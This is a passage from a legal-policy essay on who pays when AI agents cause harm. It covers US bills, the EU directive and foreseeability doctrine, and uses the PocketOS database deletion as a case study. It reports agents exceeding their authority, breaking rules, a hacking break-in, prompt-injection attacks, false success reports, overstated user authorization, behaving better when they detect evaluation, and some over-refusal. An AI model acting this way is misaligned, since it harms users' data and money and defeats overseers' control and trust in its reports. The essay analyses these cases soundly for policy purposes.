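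The victim must also persuade the court that an AI agent is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let a product liability claim go ahead, and the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as one recent sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports on bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply product liability to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a second model bill, includes a finding that rules written for tangible goods have produced inconsistent results for software.

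Under traditional product law, courts look at the product's condition when it left the seller. As the UIC Law Library points out, a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. An agent's behaviour may also depend on permissions and instructions that the deployer added later.

### Employer-style liability

Employer-style liability would make a firm pay for harm its AI agent causes, as an employer pays for harm caused by a careless delivery driver. The victim has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort was within the scope of the job. If courts extended the rule to AI agents, scope would often be the easiest element to prove, because an employee who does wrong to get the employer's work done is usually acting within the scope of the job. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were pursuing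 their assigned task.

Proving a tort is harder, because software owes no legal duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally cannot call an act legal or illegal if whoever did it has no recognised legal status. It defends the law-following AI proposal's solution of imposing actual legal duties on AI agents. A legislature could also tell courts to judge an AI's act as if a human had done it. Rhode Island's S 358, a bill introduced in 2025, would make a developer strictly liable to people who were not using its model if the model did something that would have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime had a human done it.

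Employer-style liability therefore requires fault in the agent's conduct but not in the firm's. The bookkeeping firm's client would not have to show that the firm was careless, but would have to show that the deletion was careless, which requires a benchmark that would not be needed for a break-in.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Developers would be responsible for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

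Help for third parties matters because negligence law protects strangers least, and a company in Hugging Face's position has no contract with the developer to rely on. The Hawley–Murphy bill, by comparison, goes no further than standards of recklessness and reasonable safeguards, despite Hawley's slogan. Trahan's text is a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

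### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court on four grounds. For each, the claimant would also have to prove that the fault or defect was a proximate cause of the harm.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Does reasonable care protect the developer? |
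|---|---|---|
| Careless design | A lack of reasonable care and, usually, a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes |
| Inadequate warning | A lack of reasonable care in warning of a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Express warranty | A specific promise about the product that the product did not meet | No |
| Defective condition | A defect, present at the time of sale or distribution, that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

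The bill's detailed rules on design defects fall under the first ground and partly help the claimant. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define this term. A court may also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one.

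The fourth ground is strict liability, and neither the alternative-design requirement nor this inference applies to it. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care", but the bill does not define "defective condition". If courts decided that a defect means the lack of a reasonable alternative design, the fourth ground would add little to the first. If they instead looked at what ordinary users expect, a claimant could argue that nobody expects a bookkeeping agent to delete the only copy of an invoice.

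Two definitions favour claimants. "Design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer could hardly argue that its agent's hacking had nothing to do with the design. "Harm" includes financial injury, which removes the biggest obstacle claimants face in negligence. However, the section on who may sue lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, so a company perhaps could not sue over lost invoices even though a sole trader could.

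A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the deployer asks and the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

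So the bookkeeping firm that left the permissions at their default setting would usually drop out of the federal case, however careless it was. Its client could still sue it for negligence under state law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Act would override state law only where the two conflict. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

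### EU Directive 2024/2853

The EU has gone further than the US in legislating for software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law on defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A developer that keeps control of the product through updates can also be liable for defects that appear later.

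To deal with the problem of hidden evidence, the directive lets claimants ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Claimants must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the defendant doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

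Suppose a household agent deletes a family's only copies of their photographs. The family could claim for the lost data under the directive, and if the developer refused to hand over the agent's logs, the court would presume a defect. The bookkeeping firm's client could not use the directive, which protects only human beings and excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, such as a misdirected payment.

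Under the directive, a developer can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may remove this defence for some products. This is much harder to prove than that the developer itself did not expect the defect.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim has to sue under the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

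In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone harmed by a careless deployer therefore depends on ordinary national negligence law.

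### The case against strict liability

Strict liability discourages useful deployment when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the firm. Suppose client C's suppliers gain $1,000 a year because the agent pays them sooner. The deployment now produces a net gain of $500, but a strictly liable firm would still refuse it, because it would pay for the accidents and get nothing for the faster payments. Ramakrishnan's worry about valuable models staying off the market concerns the same problem on a larger scale. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that two of Hawley's bills would make firms spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" when they could spend it on keeping America ahead in AI.

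Insurance is supposed to soften this effect, but insurers set prices from past losses, and AI agents have a short record and change every few months. A single flaw in a widely used model could also cause claims from thousands of firms at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. The difficulty of insuring these losses is a serious practical objection, but the losses still occur, and if an insurer can't price them, the supplier waiting for the $4 million can't either. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and caps their liability in return.

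A rule that makes only developers strictly liable could also make deployers less careful. The developer of the bookkeeping agent cannot see which folders the firm has let the agent access, and the firm has less reason to check that access if the developer will pay for any harm.

Haykel describes the opposite policy, which offers firms immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure, on the theory that firms will be more open if they don't fear lawsuits. Strict liability also encourages some openness, because a claimant who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less use for a firm's test reports, but the firm still has a reason to hide the accident itself.

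The Trump administration holds that existing liability law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that it would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). One argument for relying on existing law is that courts can adapt to facts that no legislature could predict. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, the policy analyst Dean Ball drafted a statute that would likewise "clarify and reinforce the common law" to hold AI firms to account.

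Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). Taken literally, that is strict liability, which existing law mostly does not provide. But the White House's own legislative framework, as The Fulcrum describes it, recommends that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools and that Congress avoid open-ended liability.

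The law that Bessent and Sacks rely on is also unsettled. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unclear whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. In an earlier statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI said that existing law would work well in some respects, but that courts might be slow to respond and leave victims uncompensated. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction rather than damages, so winning would not settle who must pay for the harm.

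### Evidence that would decide between the two rules

The most useful evidence would be the accident rate among careful firms. The case for strict liability would be strong if firms with good controls had almost as many accidents as the rest. But if nearly all serious losses came from agents with needless permissions, no approval gates or poorly isolated test environments, negligence law could already deal with them, and strict liability would mainly add cost. Incident reports could settle this only if they recorded which precautions were in place.

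A negligence claim can fail because the firm was careful or because the claimant could not find out what precautions it took. Court records would help show how often each happens. If many claims fail for lack of information, that would support strict liability, or at least European-style disclosure rules.

Comparing Europe with the US will also help test whether strict liability discourages deployment, since developers will sell similar agents under strict product liability in Europe and mostly under negligence in the US. If they delayed or withdrew European releases, that would be some evidence that it does, although the EU's AI Act and data protection rules affect the same decisions. The comparison would show little about payments or bookkeeping agents, because the EU's product liability directive excludes most of the losses they cause.

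The disaster Weil fears has not happened, so accident statistics can't settle his argument about catastrophes. Tests designed by outsiders would provide better evidence, by showing whether developers can contain their most capable agents and whether containment failures become rarer as agents become more capable.

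## Whether a firm could have foreseen what its agent did

A firm can defeat a negligence claim by proving that its agent surprised it, though this proof helps little under most strict liability rules. A reasonable firm guards only against harm it has some reason to expect, so it is not careless if it fails to prevent harm that nobody could have expected. AI agents choose their own steps, so the exact thing an agent did may never have happened before. OpenAI made part of this argument when it called its agents' behaviour in the 2026 break-ins "unprecedented".

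### One act described three ways

Suppose the bookkeeping firm asks its agent to free up storage space. The agent can't free enough in the folders it has access to. It finds an administrator's password in an old text file, logs in to the backup server and deletes three years of client backups. Lawyers could describe this in at least three ways:

- The agent used this password to reach this server.
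- The agent used a login that nobody had given it and destroyed data outside its task.
- The agent exceeded the permissions the firm had set.

How the act is described can decide the case. Nobody could have predicted it under the first description, but by late 2026 almost anyone who had read about AI agents could have predicted it under the third.

When courts ask whether harm was foreseeable, they mostly refuse to describe it in fine detail. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), Connecticut's highest court asked whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". English courts take a similar approach. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, a boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were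 foreseeable. But in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil that later caught fire and damaged a wharf, and the shipowner's side won because only fouling by the oil was foreseeable. The shipowner's side would have lost if the court had described the harm more broadly, as "damage to the wharf".

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* offers a better method, which is to ask which risks made the defendant's conduct careless. Someone who hands a child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot somebody. If the child instead drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe, that injury is outside the risk. The bookkeeping firm was careless to leave an administrator's password where its agent could read it because the agent might use it to reach and damage other systems, which is the second description. If the client complained only that the agent had no spending limit, the relevant risk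 would be overspending, and the deleted backups would be outside it.

This method also shows why the third description is too broad. An agent exceeds its permissions even if it only reads a colleague's holiday calendar without authorization. A firm that knows only that agents sometimes exceed their permissions can't tell what to protect.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that US courts may consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case. The first is duty, which a judge decides. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured a woman standing some distance away. The majority held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes reasonable care to everyone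 else, and that the jury should consider foreseeability when it decides proximate cause.

Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty stage, where a firm that wins never faces a jury, but most states have kept it. Choi's observation that duty is rarely disputed therefore fits Arizona better than New York, where judges look closely at the facts before they recognise a duty.

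At the breach stage, jurors consider the risks that a reasonable firm would have foreseen, and the exact injury doesn't have to be among them. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent.

Proximate cause requires more attention to the particular injury. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. But courts can be generous to victims. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held the death was foreseeable.

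### Abungu's test

Abungu would change only the duty stage of a negligence claim, and only when someone who has suffered personal injury sues the developer of an agent that works with little or no supervision. Judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer might win before trial by arguing that nobody could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake. Under Abungu's test, the judge would find a duty, and a jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. States such as Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let judges override it for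 policy reasons. Abungu would let them do so only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security.

Scholars such as Yavar Bathaee have asked how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own builders can't. Abungu replies that the builders chose to make the system inscrutable. They preferred large neural networks to simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. They also chose to give the system goals instead of programming each decision. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that a developer should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it built in. Developers do pay for research into how their models work, but Abungu thinks they still put performance first.

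This is a fair answer to a developer that could have made its agent more predictable but didn't. But a decision tree can't do most of what people want from a general-purpose agent, so the developer's choice was often whether to build the agent at all. Holding a developer responsible for that choice comes close to strict liability. The argument also has little force against deployers, who didn't choose the architecture. And the test would not help the bookkeeping firm's client, whose loss is not a personal injury.

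Abungu leaves proximate cause unchanged, reasoning that juries already treat both sides fairly on that issue. That may be too optimistic, because a developer that loses on duty can still tell the jury that a patient died through an unexpected chain of events.

### When someone else's act comes in between

Choi doubts that an agent's own choice can break the chain of causation, though a human's choice sometimes does. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two other people threw it on to protect themselves or their goods, and it put out Scott's eye. The court still held Shepherd liable. According to Abungu, the idea that an intervening act need not break the chain if the final injury was predictable goes back to the dissent in this case.

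Deliberate wrongdoing by someone else is more likely to break the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car and a man's match set it alight. Kentucky's highest court thought the railway could be liable if the man had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire. The later *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is stricter with defendants. Even another person's crime doesn't excuse them if the risk of that crime was part of what made their conduct negligent.

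This rule also applies when a user defeats an agent's safeguards. Suppose a user tells a payments agent that he is the finance director, the agent skips its approval gate, and the user sends a supplier's money to himself. If a false job title was enough, the developer built the gate badly. The gate was meant to stop exactly this kind of fraud, so the user's crime should not excuse the developer. If the user instead spent weeks on a method that was new even to specialists, the developer has a good defence, mainly because it wasn't careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's guardrails. This would let prosecutors charge the user, but wouldn't by itself release the developer from a civil claim.

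A stranger can also take control of an agent through "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The agent may then follow them as if its user had given them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added new instructions to the document, and the agent then removed people from a chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

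Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural weakness, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. A deployer that lets an agent read any web page and also move money should expect someone to attempt prompt injection, so the attacker's crime is unlikely to break the chain of causation. The deployer's position is better if the attacker's instructions were on a site it had good reason to trust, such as a tax authority's.

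### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

The constitution was one of many attacks in the experiment. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and their own virtual machines, and let them run commands with almost no restrictions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

The study reports eleven cases of failure. One agent promised a stranger that it would keep a secret. To protect the secret, it wiped its own email setup and reported success, but the message was still in the mailbox. The same agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but sent the full email containing it when asked for the email. A researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel, and got the agent to delete its memory files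 and hand over administrator access.

In five other cases, the agents resisted. One refused to forge an email's sender address no matter how the researcher justified the request, and another rejected more than fourteen versions of a fake system command.

The researchers looked for what can go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. Their agents were also prototypes with far more freedom than a careful firm would allow. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these kinds of harm were foreseeable from early 2026, but it can't show whether a particular precaution was worth its cost.

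### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things they weren't authorised to do. They built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They ran each task with four models, three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

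In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions, and in 23.5% under the ordinary pressures of a task. So a deployer can't assume that its agent will behave as long as nobody attacks it. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could finish a job only by breaking a workplace rule, such as one requiring two signatures before a payment. They tested 12 models that anyone can download. In some runs, the software also instructed the agent to keep going until it had finished, and made it resume if it stopped early.

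| Where the agent could find the rule | Rule broken, no pressure to finish | Rule broken, pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. Under pressure to finish, they broke rules kept in documents at rates ranging from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another. A deployer that keeps its rules in a staff handbook and tells its agent never to give up can now find published evidence that the agent may break those rules.

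Wording matters for coding agents too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents doing harmless tasks took actions that users hadn't asked for. When the researchers removed the sentence that set out what Claude Code was allowed to do, the rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A later study, *SNARE* (2026), found that coding agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of its tasks.

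The researchers designed these tests to tempt agents into overstepping, so a firm should not expect one office task in five to go wrong. But even an agent that oversteps only once in 2,000 tasks will do so about every 20 days if it handles 100 tasks a day. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused permitted ones that looked risky.

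### Developers' warnings

Developers publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 does "sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports testing for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls. It found these behaviours significantly less likely than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a warning to anyone still using the older model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised.

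A deployer that chose a model after such a warning can hardly call a destructive action unforeseeable. How much a deployer should have read depends on the kind of firm it is. A bank with its own engineers should study the system card, but a dentist who buys a scheduling agent from a reseller may not know which model it uses. A court would probably expect the dentist to read only the reseller's instructions.

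The warnings are also evidence against the developer, but they are general. "Destructive actions" could mean a deleted draft or a deleted hospital database, so a deployer can't tell from the phrase how much to spend on prevention.

### Published incidents as notice

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that news reports alone should make deployers aware of the danger. Agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions in published incidents, so deployers know or ought to know that this kind of harm can happen. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and no defence. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw it. They extend the argument to agents that employees use without approval, because directors ought to know that this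 is common.

The argument relies mostly on Australian and English law, and the paper promotes a registration system that would supply the limits it calls for. The argument is still persuasive for the kinds of harm that have made the news, such as deleted data. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures.

The argument is less persuasive for other kinds of harm. In US courts, a claimant who relies on earlier accidents usually has to show that they were substantially similar, although judges tend to relax this requirement when the only issue is whether the defendant had notice. A report that a coding agent wiped a database is good notice to a firm that lets its agent delete records, but poor notice to a shop whose agent libels a supplier. The date of deployment also matters, because a firm that deployed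 an agent in January 2025 had far fewer reports to read than one that did so in December 2026. And if unpredictability alone made harm foreseeable, every harm would be foreseeable, which is also the problem with the "exceeded its permissions" description.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test part of this argument. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

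### Hindsight

After an agent has deleted a firm's backups, the deletion seems to have been easy to foresee. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this hindsight effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay. Among those who knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Telling people to ignore hindsight made no significant difference.

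Hindsight bias could be stronger for AI agents because jurors have few everyday experiences to compare them with. Suppose an approval gate costs $10,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $1 million. Under the Learned Hand test, a firm is negligent for not having the gate only if the yearly chance of the loss is above 1%. Based on the firm's records before the accident, the chance was 0.2%. A juror who knows that the loss happened may easily estimate the chance at 2%, and would then find a careful firm negligent.

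But foreseeability alone doesn't make a firm liable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. The House of Lords still found no negligence, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. Similarly, it can be reasonable for a firm to accept errors it knows its agent will make. If an agent sends 20,000 appointment reminders a year, two go to the wrong person, and each mistake costs $50, no sensible firm would pay someone $10,000 to check them all.

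Hindsight would turn negligence into something like strict liability only if jurors also overestimated the danger or ignored the cost of precautions. That is a real risk, but making foreseeability harder to prove is a poor remedy because it would also defeat claims against firms that ignored clear warnings. Judges can instead require claimants to name a specific precaution and exclude evidence that nobody had at the time. The firm's test results from before the accident also help limit hindsight.

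### Evidence that would settle the question

Part of the dispute is a question of law that only appeal courts can settle. If they ruled that a jury should describe an agent's act in terms of the risk that made the firm careless, there would be much less room to argue over wording.

The factual part of foreseeability requires records of ordinary use, including tasks where nothing went wrong. News reports and temptation tests show what agents can do, but a firm deciding whether to buy a safeguard needs to know how often agents with similar permissions do those things in similar work.

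Forecasts would be the most direct test of the claim that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. Before a release, independent testers could list the kinds of harm they expect and deposit the list with a regulator, so that hindsight could not influence it. A year later, someone could compare the list with the incidents that happened. Courts should be skeptical of the claim if nearly all of the incidents were on the list, and take it more seriously if many were missing.

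## What a firm would have to show about its agent

Most of the evidence about whether a firm took reasonable care is in its own files. A firm without records may still win if the claimant can't find out what happened, but if the case reaches a jury, the firm has little evidence to counter a judgment made in hindsight. Monroy therefore wants deployers to document their risk controls, even for agents that later exceed their intended limits.

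A court would probably start with evidence about the firm's decision to use an agent and end with evidence about its response to warnings. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a useful test of each kind of evidence because the deployer and the cloud provider both published detailed accounts, which disagree on an important point.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

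Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it came across a login that didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete live data. A single command wiped the database in nine seconds, and appeared to delete the backups too.

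The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

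### Why the firm gave the task to an agent

The best evidence on this point is a dated document, written before the agent started work, that compares the agent with the alternatives for the particular task. In it, the firm should explain what mistakes it expected, how bad they could be, and why the agent needed to act alone instead of proposing changes for a person to make. Sales material from the agent's maker is much weaker evidence.

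Crane argues that PocketOS used the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules, in a popular tool. That would help against a complaint that the company had bought something cheap and unsuitable, but it doesn't explain why the agent could act by itself where it could find a key to the live system. Staging work suits a coding agent because mistakes there are supposed to be harmless, but they are harmless only if staging is separate from the live system.

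Cursor's maker could show what it told customers about safe use. Crane quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging live systems. If PocketOS relied on that description, the description helps PocketOS and counts against Cursor's maker. Railway could hardly say it hadn't expected agents, since it had promoted a service for connecting AI tools to its platform the day before. However, the agent sent its command through an older interface instead of that service.

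### How closely the tests resembled real use

A useful test uses the same model version, tools and permissions as the live system, and includes ordinary problems such as expired passwords and missing files. The firm should set the pass mark beforehand and keep every result. A high score on a public benchmark shows that the model is capable, but is weak evidence of what it will do when one company's login fails.

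A revealing test for PocketOS would have made a login fail while a stray key was within the agent's reach. Even a small company could plant a dummy key that only records when it is used, then check whether the agent tried it. A court should expect more from Cursor's maker, which could run thousands of such trials and spread the cost over all its customers.

Crane says Railway's chief executive told him that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals", or tests, for this. Railway would need to produce those tests. If they covered deletions through its website but not through the interface the agent used, that would suggest Railway knew of the danger and checked only part of it.

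### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a firm runs its agent 3,000 times and sees no failures. If each run has a chance p of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1% per run. If the agent then does 50,000 runs a year, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 50 failures a year.

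| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit per run | Failures a year at that limit (50,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the agent's estimated failure rate only to about 0.16%, so a firm has little statistical reason to hide one. If the firm then changes the agent, it can't simply add the old failure-free runs to the new ones, because the old runs tested a different system.

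The 3,000 runs must also be independent and representative. If a firm runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the repeats add little evidence, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. If PocketOS had tested its agent on a machine without the stray key, no number of clean runs would have revealed the danger.

This kind of proof is even weaker if the agent can recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, and more easily for agent tasks than for chats. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the 3,000 test runs and always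 behaves well in those. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which would allow 250 failures a year.

A firm can reduce this problem by replaying real tasks from its own records, or by letting the agent propose actions on live work for a few weeks without carrying them out. Neither method provides enough trials to rule out a rare disaster. Fifty misfiled drafts a year may be acceptable from a useful agent, but one deleted database probably isn't, so the firm also has to show what limited the damage from a single failure.

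### Permissions and written rules

Good proof of an agent's permissions is a list, exported from the systems themselves, of every account and key the agent could reach, with what each one could do, why the task needed it, who approved it and when it expired. Stronger proof is a test in which the firm told the agent to do something forbidden and the system blocked it. Instructions telling the agent to be careful are weak proof, because they depend on the agent obeying.

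PocketOS had written rules. After the deletion, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not cover commands to a cloud provider, though its purpose was obvious. The token let the agent delete the live database. Crane himself concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". By April 2026, it was publicly known that some agents tended to break rules.

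PocketOS never meant to give the agent the token. But an agent can technically reach any key in a file it can read, and a firm that checked only the access it had deliberately granted would have missed this one. The company's best answer is that it didn't know how powerful the token was. Crane says that Railway gave no warning when he created it, and that all Railway tokens had the same unlimited power.

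Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace or a single project, but that the process didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and that the easiest path gave the token "more access than the work required". A court would want to see the screen as it looked on the day Crane created the token. PocketOS was careless to pick the broadest token if the screen offered a clear choice, but if it didn't, Abdelwahab's account is close to an admission by Railway. If staging and live data belonged to the same project, even a project-level token might not have saved the database unless PocketOS had also limited the token to staging.

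Cursor's maker would have to show what the agent could do by default on a customer's machine. A reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's user forum about a different deletion, explains that a setting called External-File Protection limited only the agent's editing tools, not terminal commands, which could delete the same files. A customer who turned that setting on could easily think it covered those commands too.

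Permissions determine what an agent can reach, but an agent may need a powerful tool for one harmless purpose. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore distinguish access control from "action control", which applies at the moment the agent acts. Railway checked that the token was valid but had no check on whether this deletion made sense.

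### Which actions needed approval

A firm should be able to show which of its agent's actions waited for a person's approval, what that person saw before confirming, and how often people refused. The approval requirement is most convincing if the service that carries out the action enforces it, so that the agent can't skip it. If the records show 4,000 approvals, no refusals and an average of two seconds per approval, the requirement probably provided very little oversight.

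The agent's settings at the time of the incident also matter. Another reply on Cursor's forum, in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, describes an automatic mode that runs the agent's commands without asking the user to confirm them. The user could instead choose to confirm every command, or to let only listed commands run automatically. If PocketOS had switched confirmation off, Cursor's maker would point to that choice. PocketOS would reply that the product was advertised as having guardrails for this situation. The outcome might depend on how clearly the product warned users when they turned confirmation off.

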